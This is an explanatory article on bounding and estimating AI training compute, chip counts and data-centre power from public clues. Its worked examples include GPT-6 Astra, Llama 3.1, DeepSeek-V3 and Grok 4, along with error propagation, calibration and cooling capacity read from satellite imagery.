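# Deriving bounds on AI training compute and hardware from first principles

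## What a bound is and how one is built

Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable models of their time, seldom publish how much computing, hardware or electricity goes into them. Regulators, investors and forecasters have to estimate these quantities from things they can see, such as a chip's specification sheet, a building, a grid connection or a budget. The result may be a best guess or a bound, which is a value that the true quantity cannot pass as long as stated premises hold. The same reasoning applies to quantities that nobody can measure yet, such as the size of the largest training run possible in 2030.

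OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a typical case. The company said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) at its Stargate site in Texas, in its largest training run so far. Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), reported the chip count and location but not the total computation, so outsiders can only infer it.

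Such gaps are normal. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale and found that the average had fallen from 58 to about 41 in a year. Training compute was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. AI21 Labs gave a training compute figure for the 2024 edition (6.00 × 10²³ operations) but none for 2025. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and xAI all scored zero on basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, according to the project's results page (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

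### Counting operations

The unit of computing is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step. *Estimation*, the notes on methods that the research organisation Epoch AI publishes with its database of AI models, counts such a step as two FLOP, so counting it as one gives half the total. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second.

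Training compute is the total FLOP used in a model's final training run. It excludes the experiments that precede the run, which can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5 by this definition, but probably more once the experiments are counted. It is also unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute of a large model that wrote its training data.

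A chip's peak rate is its theoretical maximum computing speed, and it depends on the number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. For the H100, a widely used AI chip, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Both figures assume "sparsity", in which the chip skips zeros placed in a fixed pattern. The rates are half as high without it, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet. To Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs don't use sparsity, so the useful peaks are about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Because 1,979 trillion is both the 16-bit rate with sparsity and the 8-bit rate without it, confusing the two can introduce a factor-of-2 error.

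That 8-bit peak, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, also defines the H100-equivalent, the unit Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses to compare different chips. In November 2026, the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI, *Trends in AI*, 2026), or about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

No training run reaches the peak. Chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and the share of the peak that does useful work, the utilisation, is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs. With it the basic chain is complete: chips × time × peak rate × utilisation. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI model of 2020 that took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's older V100. The V100's 16-bit peak is 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a day has 86,400 seconds. Assuming 30 percent utilisation,

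2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### From chips to electricity

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy used in an hour at a rate of one watt. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so it uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour at full load. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, 1.82 times what the eight chips draw by themselves, and Epoch AI adds another 14 percent for the other computing equipment in the building. The total is about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power per chip, where IT power is everything that servers and networking draw, excluding cooling.

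Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a facility's total energy divided by the energy its IT equipment uses, accounts for cooling and other building loads. Google's data centres averaged a PUE of 1.09 in 2025. PUE is higher at peak power than on average over the year because hot days need more cooling. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Under those assumptions, a hall of 100,000 H100s would need about 145 megawatts of IT power and between 174 and 203 megawatts in total.

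The same conversions can be run backwards to check disclosures. Besides its FLOP total, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours. If the chips were H100s computing at 16 bits, and the energy figure covers only IT equipment, that much electricity could have powered 1.4 to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed. The disclosed 6.0 × 10²³ is 32 to 43 percent of that, which is within the usual range for utilisation. This doesn't prove either disclosure, since the chip type is a guess, but a result of 3 percent or 300 percent would have shown that something was wrong.

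### Upper bounds, lower bounds and point estimates

An upper bound is a value that the true quantity cannot exceed if the premises hold, and a lower bound is one it cannot fall below. Even a crude bound can settle a question without information from the developer. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* refers in its text to 100,000 "server racks" instead of GPUs. Each rack of the type in question holds 72 GPUs and, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), draws about 140 kilowatts. So 100,000 racks would draw 14 gigawatts, at a time when the largest AI data centres were only approaching 1 gigawatt. The figure in the headline is therefore the correct one.

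Bounding Astra's training compute takes more premises. For the upper bound, we assume that the run fitted inside one data centre no larger than Colossus 2, lasted at most 120 days and used every chip at its full 8-bit peak, which gives 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For the lower bound, we assume that 100,000 chips ran for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation, each only as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, although Astra's chips were from the newer and faster Blackwell generation. This gives 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The upper bound is about 130 times the lower bound.

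A point estimate is a single best guess. The geometric midpoint of the bracket, about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, would be a poor point estimate because bounds only rule values out and don't make the middle likelier than the ends. A point estimate from any method also needs an error range before readers can tell which values it excludes.

Both ends of the Astra bracket assume a duration of 90 to 120 days, which Infobae printed without a source. If the run took 45 days, the lower bound is twice as high as it should be and is therefore invalid. It is also invalid if the 100,000 chips worked together only near the end of the run.

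### How firm the premises are

Physical laws are the firmest premises for a bound. For example, the electricity a chip draws ends up as heat, whatever the chip's design. Geometric premises are almost as firm, though the analyst may apply correct geometry to the wrong layout. For example, a solar panel catches only the sunlight that falls on its area, and a signal between two buildings has to cross the distance between them.

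Engineering practice is a weaker basis for a bound because engineers tend to improve on it. Utilisation of 30 to 50 percent, for example, is what they have achieved so far. Epoch AI assumes that power usage effectiveness (PUE) fell from 1.23 in 2008 to 1.08 in 2025, so a bound based on the 2008 value would no longer hold.

The accounting premise that a developer cannot put more chips into a run than it controls is certain, but outsiders have to estimate what each company controls, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does for five leading developers. Bounds based on the "largest known data centre" have a similar problem, because Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Economic premises, such as "no company would spend that much", are less certain still because companies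 can change their spending decisions.

Analogy is the weakest basis for a bound because nothing forces a past pattern to continue. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. Anyone who extended that pattern to GPT-5 would have greatly overestimated its training compute, because OpenAI had found a way to improve performance with less compute in the later stages of training.

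A bound is only as firm as its weakest premise. The upper bound on Astra multiplies together a manufacturer's specification, an incomplete inventory and an unsourced number of days, so it is about as trustworthy as the number of days. Allowing a full year instead of 120 days removes most of that doubt but raises the bound to 9.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Capping utilisation at 50 percent instead of 100 percent halves the bound, but the bound then fails if OpenAI's engineers did unusually well and exceeded 50 percent. A cap of 100 percent avoids this risk because utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent by definition. The firmest bounds are often the loosest because they leave out the premises that would tighten them.

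### Errors in a chain of factors

Most of these calculations are order-of-magnitude estimates, which aim to get within a factor of ten or so. The estimator breaks an unknown quantity into factors that are easier to guess, then multiplies them. For example, Infobae's cost estimate for Astra assumes 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour. The low ends multiply to $540 million and the high ends to just over $1 billion, which the article rounds to a range of $500 million to $1 billion. That range is narrow for a cost OpenAI has not disclosed, because the calculation assumes that the input ranges are correct. Any error in them carries through to the result.

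The width of such a range depends on how the errors in the factors combine. Suppose an estimate multiplies four factors, each known to within a factor of 2, so that the true value lies between half the guess and twice the guess. In the worst case, all four guesses are off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, and the product is off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

Usually some guesses will be too high and others too low, and part of the error will cancel. Logarithms make this precise, because they turn multiplication into addition. If the errors are independent, their logarithms add in quadrature: square them, add the squares and take the root. With rᵢ for the uncertainty of each factor and R for that of the product,

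log R = √[(log r₁)² + (log r₂)² + (log r₃)² + (log r₄)²].

For four factors of 2 this is √4 × log 2, or 2 log 2, so R = 4. The combined range runs from a quarter of the estimate to four times the estimate. (The formula treats "within a factor of 2" as a statement of probability, say 90 percent, with errors that follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. R then holds at the same 90 percent.)

The figure of 4 applies to point estimates. An upper bound requires setting every factor to its extreme, which gives 16, because the errors might not cancel, even if they probably will.

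Quadrature also shows which factors are most worth estimating better. If one factor is uncertain by 10x and three others by 2x each, the product is uncertain by about 13x. Learning the three less uncertain factors exactly would only reduce that to 10x.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the errors in the four factors are independent. An estimator who imagines that a training run went smoothly will overestimate both the utilisation and the number of productive days. If the errors in two of the four factors are linked in this way, the combined uncertainty rises from 4 to about 5.5, and if all four are, it is back at 16. Occasionally a shared assumption makes errors partly offset each other. Someone who infers the number of chips from a building's power supply, and wrongly assumes a newer chip that draws more power, will count too few chips but overestimate the speed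 of each. Telling these cases apart requires checking where each number came from. The chip count for Astra, for instance, appears in several news reports, but they all go back to OpenAI and its supplier, so their agreement adds little.

### Calibration

A calibration check tests error ranges by applying the estimation method to cases where the true value later became known and recording how often the range contained it. 90 percent ranges should contain the true value about nine times in ten. If they contain it six times in ten, they are too narrow.

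Overconfidence is common, including in language models. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) describes a test in which models gave ranges for questions such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, at confidence levels from 90 to 99.8 percent. The ranges contained the true answer less often than those levels implied. A statistical correction that adjusts the width of the ranges based on past misses removed nearly all of this gap.

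A method for estimating training compute can be tested on models whose developers published a figure. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* separates these from models whose compute Epoch AI estimated, with 90 percent ranges that run from a factor of 3 to a factor of 31 either way. In a fair test, the estimator commits to a range before seeing the published figure. If the estimator instead adjusts the method until it matches the known figures, the match is much weaker evidence that the method will work on the next case. Epoch AI acknowledges, for example, that its model for estimating a data centre's power from its cooling equipment had larger errors before it tuned the model on its reference data.

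Small samples are a further problem. If a method's 90 percent ranges contain the true value only 70 percent of the time, the method will still get nine or more right in about 15 percent of ten-range tests, by chance.

The disclosed cases aren't a random sample, either. In the Stanford index, developers that release their models' weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone run the model) scored higher than closed developers in every area of disclosure. An estimator who practises on published figures is therefore probably practising on the more open companies. If the estimator's ranges contain the true value 90 percent of the time in that practice, similar ranges for GPT-6 Astra may deserve less than 90 percent confidence.

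## The training compute of a model whose developer does not publish it

Analysts usually estimate a language model's training compute in one of two ways. They can calculate how many arithmetic operations the model's design requires, using its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Or they can calculate how many operations the training chips could have performed during the run. A few developers have published enough for both calculations, and analysts can use those models to check which assumptions are reliable when a developer publishes less.

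### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, chunks that are typically a few characters long. For each token, every layer of the model multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the products. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model forwards over one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter.

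Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. In every layer this takes two calculations, each as large as the forward one. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, so that training can adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so the calculation can carry on backwards from there. The backward pass therefore costs 4 FLOP per parameter and the two passes together cost 6. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens,

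training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

If the developer runs through the same text more than once, D counts every pass.

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on preparing multilingual training data, uses this rule to compare its models with others. Three of the models in the comparison have 3 billion parameters each, but they trained on 1 trillion, 9 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, so their training compute ranges from 1.8 × 10²² to 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A parameter count is therefore of little use for estimating compute without a token count.

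For "mixture-of-experts" models, N should be the number of active parameters, the ones that each token passes through. These models divide most of their parameters into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters in the other experts add no compute for that token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion for each token.

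The rule leaves out the comparisons a model makes between each token and others in the same sequence, in a step called attention. The compute these comparisons take depends on the length of the sequence as well as the size of the model. NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on one sequence. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, that is 2.65 × 10¹² FLOP per token, 9 percent more than 6 × N. The attention formula in Epoch AI's documentation gives an excess of 8 percent. By that formula, the comparisons for a sequence 16 times as long would take more compute than all the work the rule counts.

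In small models the rule can instead overestimate compute. The original Transformer of 2017, from which most language models descend, had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count is 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which hold 62 million parameters but only require looking up a row. In a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, such tables hold a negligible share of the total.

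### What utilisation measures

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at the utilisation, as in the ImageGPT example above. For closed models, the hardware method is often the only option, because their developers sometimes mention a number of chips or a budget but seldom the number of parameters or tokens.

Utilisation counts only the operations that the model requires, not everything the chips do. To save memory, for example, some developers discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. This can add another 2 FLOP per parameter per token, which both 6 × N × D and the utilisation figure exclude. The two methods therefore measure the same quantity, and anyone who knows the other inputs to both can solve for the utilisation.

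### A check on two disclosed models

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are old models, but their developers published everything this check needs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the parameters and tokens for Llama, and Meta's model card, a summary of the model's specifications, gives the chip-hours. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives all three for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same peak rate but slower connections between chips.

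| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| 6 × N × D | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 2.664 million |
| Chip-hours at full 16-bit peak | 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Implied utilisation | 35% | 35% |

If Meta and DeepSeek had published only the chip-hours, an estimator who assumed the usual utilisation of 30 to 50 percent would have calculated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama and 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3. Both ranges contain the value from the other method.

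This is encouraging, but it's a weak test because the range of 30 to 50 percent summarises experience with runs like these, so it ought to fit them. There is also no independent measurement to compare with. Meta published a total for Llama, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it matches 6 × N × D so closely that Meta probably used the same formula.

Meta's engineers reported a higher utilisation than the table implies, between 38 and 43 percent depending on the stage of training. Attention may explain part of the gap, since adding NVIDIA's 9 percent for it raises the implied figure from 35 to almost 38 percent. Lost time probably explains some of the rest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from failures in their memory, and the chip-hours may include time when chips sat idle during restarts. Multiplying all the chip-hours by a reported utilisation of 41 percent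 would have overestimated the training compute by 19 percent.

DeepSeek-V3 is harder to estimate because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format. The chip's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, but doubling the peak rate doesn't double the useful work, because other parts of a run, such as moving data between chips, don't speed up. The run reached only 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. An estimator who assumed 30 to 50 percent of that peak would have arrived at 5.7 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.7 to 2.9 times too high. Applying the same percentages to the 16-bit peak would have given a more accurate estimate.

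The chips also set a hard limit that exposes larger mistakes. Wrongly using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in the rule would have given 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times what the chips could have done in the reported time at their 8-bit peak.

### Grok 4 and the number format

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing its parameters, tokens or training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, as much as 100,000 H100s running for 102 days. It started from what it knew about Grok 3 and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up from there, using public statements from xAI that it describes as often vague. (The same chip-hours underlie its estimate of the run's electricity use.) In a separate summary of its findings, Epoch AI put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and called it the largest known training run to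 date.

H100s running at their full 16-bit peak would do 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million GPU-hours. A total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 57 percent of that, which would be unusually high utilisation for a large run. Against the 8-bit peak it is 28 percent, slightly below the usual range. Epoch AI does not give a number format or a utilisation in its analysis of the run. The GPU-hours and the FLOP total may also rest on different assumptions, since they come from separate pages.

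Utilisation of 30 to 50 percent would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits and 5.3 to 8.8 × 10²⁶ at 8 bits. The published estimate falls between the two ranges. If xAI matched DeepSeek and Meta by reaching 35 percent of the 16-bit peak, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁶. So an estimate of the FLOP could be wrong by a factor of about 2 even if the chip-hours were known exactly.

Reinforcement learning makes the conversion even harder. In this kind of training, the model generates answers to problems, and the developer's software rewards the good ones. The model generates text one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch parameters from memory again for each token, so they spend much of their time waiting. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

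How much utilisation falls during reinforcement learning is uncertain. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training on H800s. For reinforcement learning, it gives 5 to 20 percent in the body but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. If half of Grok 4's chip-hours went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation and half to ordinary training at 40 percent, the total at 16-bit precision would be 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of the published estimate.

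Counting operations also leaves the compute used in post-training (the tuning that follows the main run) uncertain. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes another 6, so the total is 8 × N × D for N active parameters and D generated tokens if the developer trains on everything the model generates. But developers may discard many of the answers, and outsiders rarely know how many tokens the model generated. In 2024 estimators could ignore post-training, since it took only 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. By September 2025, Epoch AI was citing an estimate that developers could scale up newer, reasoning-focused post-training tenfold every four months.

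### From a budget to a range

Sometimes the only clue to a model's training compute is its training cost. After the academic Ethan Mollick wrote about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic contacted him with a correction, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Anthropic told him that the model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

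To turn a budget into computation, an estimator divides it by the hourly price of a chip, which gives chip-hours, and then applies the hardware method:

FLOP = (budget ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak rate × utilisation.

Epoch AI derived a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP from Anthropic's remark about cost. Plausible inputs roughly reproduce both ends. A budget of $30 million at $3 per H100-hour buys 10 million hours, which at 30 percent of the 16-bit peak gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A budget of $60 million at $2 per hour buys 30 million hours, which at 50 percent of the 8-bit peak gives 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The budgets differ only twofold, and the rest of the tenfold spread comes from the price, the utilisation and the number format.

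The upper end has independent support because Anthropic itself ruled out 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower end depends on what "a few tens of millions" means. If it means $20 million, the cheaper case falls to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below Epoch AI's range. The estimate also depends on what Anthropic counted as training. DeepSeek's cost of $5.576 million for V3, calculated at $2 per chip-hour, excludes all earlier research and experiments. If Anthropic's figure includes such costs, the final run was smaller than the budget suggests.

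### The ceiling set by a whole fleet

A developer's total computing capacity puts an upper bound on the compute used in any one training run, even when the developer reveals nothing about that run. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its total available computing capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

Converting power into a number of chips requires knowing which chips use it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assigns 2,090 watts of IT power to a GB200, a Blackwell chip 2.53 times as fast as the H100, which needs about 1,450 watts. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could therefore have run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI infers the mix from Nvidia's sales and estimates 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Starting instead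 from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025, it gets 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives about 506,000 and the power method about 384,000.

If OpenAI had put all 1.74 million H100-equivalents into one training run for 100 days, at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak, the run would have reached

1.74 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

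A strict upper bound should assume 100 percent utilisation, which raises the figure to 3.0 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Even the original figure is 24 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

The ceiling is this loose because a company also uses its chips for work other than training the model in question. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference, meaning running finished models for users. Most of the other half probably went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for only 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024.

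Denain and Wu found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6 percent) and Z.ai (12.3 percent), whose stock-market filings disclosed their research spending. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 percent of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model, which may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent. In each round of their simulation, Denain and Wu applied the same utilisation and chip price to every model, a cautious choice that treats the errors as linked.

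Multiplying the ceiling by these shares gives a rough estimate. Over a full year at 40 percent utilisation, OpenAI's fleet of late 2025 could do 4.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If half of that goes to research and development, and 9.6 percent of that half to final runs, all the models OpenAI releases in a year share 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is not a bound, because OpenAI could give a single run a much larger share. The calculation also combines a share from 2024 with a fleet from the end of 2025, and treats a share of spending as a share of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably get more than 9.6 percent of the operations.

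### Reading compute off benchmark scores

When a developer reveals neither hardware nor budget, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training compute it knows, with the score rising as compute grows. It then uses each curve to find the compute that would normally produce the score of the model in question, and takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks.

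To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true value was 3.8 × 10²⁵. The worst estimate was for DeepSeek-V2, a predecessor of V3, at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP compared with a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴.

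DeepSeek-V2's error points to the method's main weakness, which is that the curves assume a model turns compute into performance about as efficiently as the reference models did. If its developer has found a better way to train, the method overestimates the compute used. Training methods improve every year, so estimates for newer models tend to be too high. Epoch AI limited the reference set to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and declined to apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the others. It also excluded reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which improve their scores by computing for longer when they answer a question.

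High scores cause a further problem, which follows from the shape of the curve. On a standard S-curve, where a score s runs from 0 to 1, the compute that corresponds to it is

log C = a + (1/k) × ln[s ÷ (1 − s)],

where a and k describe the particular benchmark. The slope of this expression is 1 ÷ [k × s × (1 − s)], which equals 4/k at a score of 50 percent and 51/k at a score of 98 percent. An error of one percentage point in the score therefore shifts the estimate, on a logarithmic scale, about 13 times as far near the top of the benchmark as in the middle. Benchmarks that leading models have nearly mastered are almost useless for this purpose.

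Compute figures estimated from benchmark scores also can't be used to test whether more compute leads to better scores, because the estimates already assume that it does. Epoch AI marks these entries in its database so that researchers can remove them.

For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, the method gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI later assumed, for illustration, that OpenAI had spent around $200 million on the model's main training run. At $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent of the chip's peak 16-bit throughput, that buys 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is more than twice the method's estimate, but the gap is within the method's normal error.

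### Does a better model need more compute?

Until 2025, it was reasonable to assume that a better model had used at least as much compute as a weaker one from the same developer. Epoch AI relied on this assumption for Inflection-2.5, a chatbot model from 2024. The developer said the model had used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But the developer had also disclosed 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI recorded the same figure for Inflection-2.5.

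GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, although it probably used less training compute. New post-training techniques had made it possible to cut the compute for the main training run roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, spending $20 million on ordinary training and $2 million on the new post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million on ordinary training and $2 million on the old post-training. The exact saving is uncertain and depends on the benchmark.

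Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose the smaller run, instead of applying the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because it was short of time. Larger models need longer and more expensive experiments, OpenAI didn't have enough suitable training data for the new techniques, and Anthropic was ahead of it in coding. If so, the drop was temporary. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run so far, which fits that prediction.

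For estimators, the lesson is that a predecessor's compute is not a lower bound.

### How wide the error range should be

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three grades, and each grade stands for a 90 percent range:

- **Confident:** within a factor of 3 either way.
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10.
- **Speculative:** within a factor of 31, or one and a half orders of magnitude.

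Epoch AI grades a compute estimate "confident" if the developer published the figures, or if only the utilisation is missing, because its plausible range of 30 to 50 percent is narrow. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training on one V100 chip for a week, but not the number format or whether they used the chip's fastest circuits. These omissions could change the result by a factor of 4, so Epoch AI treats such a case as "likely". An estimate is "speculative" if it rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and the training time. The documentation gives GPT-4 as an example. The top of the range for this grade is nearly 1,000 times the bottom.

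Ranges this wide can leave it unclear whether a model exceeds a regulatory threshold. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably exceeded that threshold, and another 22 that it thought were below it but couldn't confidently rule out being above. The 90 percent range of a "likely" estimate excludes the threshold only if the estimate is below 10²⁴ or above 10²⁶ FLOP.

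### Models released in 2026

Estimates for the models of 2026 have been based on little more than trends and guesses about hardware. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run of mid-2026. This is an argument from analogy with earlier models, and such arguments can fail, as they did for GPT-5.

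A forum commenter informally guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The comment assumes that a leading company had 1 to 2 gigawatts of power in late 2025 and could devote 300 megawatts to one run. That would power about 200,000 H100s, which would do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40 percent of their 8-bit peak. The arithmetic is correct, but the 300 megawatts, the three months and the 8-bit format are all assumptions, and DeepSeek-V3 reached less than half of the 40 percent utilisation at 8 bits.

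The commenter also argued that Mythos was large enough to make good use of so much compute. This argument uses the 6 × N × D rule to work back from compute to model size. If the best ratio is 120 tokens per active parameter, then D = 120 × N, the compute is 720 × N², and 10²⁷ FLOP corresponds to about 1.2 trillion active parameters. But the ratio varies widely. Meta used 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B, while DeepSeek used 400 per active parameter for V3. At those ratios, the same compute would suit a model with between 650 billion and 2.1 trillion active parameters. Anthropic hasn't published the number of active parameters in Mythos.

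## A data centre's capacity read from its cooling equipment

The estimate for Claude Mythos started from a forum commenter's assumption of 300 megawatts. For many large sites, outsiders can get a better figure from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI finds this equipment in satellite photographs, works out how much heat it can remove, and converts that into electrical power, then into a number of chips and FLOP/s.

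### Why cooling limits power

Energy is conserved, so the energy that enters a building as electricity must either leave or build up inside. Almost all of it leaves as heat. Chips heat up as current passes through them, and the air moved by their fans produces heat through friction as it slows down. Computers do no other lasting work, and the light that carries their results out through optical fibres takes very little energy with it. A hall of computers that draws 200 megawatts therefore gives off about 200 megawatts of heat.

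Heat can build up indoors only briefly. If 1,000 tonnes of water absorbed the output of that hall, it would warm by 10 kelvin (the same as 10 degrees Celsius) in about three and a half minutes. After that, the cooling equipment has to remove heat as fast as the chips produce it, or the operator has to slow the chips down. Over any longer period, then,

power drawn ≤ cooling capacity.

Cooling capacity gives only an upper bound on a site's power draw. Operators may install cooling before the chips arrive, or keep spare units in case some break down, so the site may draw much less than its cooling would allow.

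Large cooling systems are also hard to hide. A cubic metre of air that warms by 10 kelvin carries away about 12 kilojoules, so removing 200 megawatts this way takes nearly 17,000 cubic metres of air every second. That requires many fans, which most operators put on the roof or in rows beside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the database's launch announcement, gives cooling as a key reason why outsiders can find big data centres.

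### From fans to megawatts

An analyst must first identify the type of equipment. Air-cooled chillers are boxes that work like large refrigerators, with many small fans that blow air over a coil of refrigerant. Cooling towers have fewer and much larger fans. They expose warm water to moving air, so some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. Dry coolers and air-cooled condensers can have large fans too, but they evaporate no water. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, most features of a large data centre are recognisable at 50 centimetres per pixel, but seeing the fans on chillers generally requires a resolution finer than 30 centimetres.

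The type of cooling equipment matters because evaporation removes so much heat. Evaporating one kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, as much as warming 240 kilograms of air by 10 kelvin. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The fans turned out to be part of air-cooled condensers. This error was large enough to notice from the building's size, but a result 1.5 times too high might have looked plausible.

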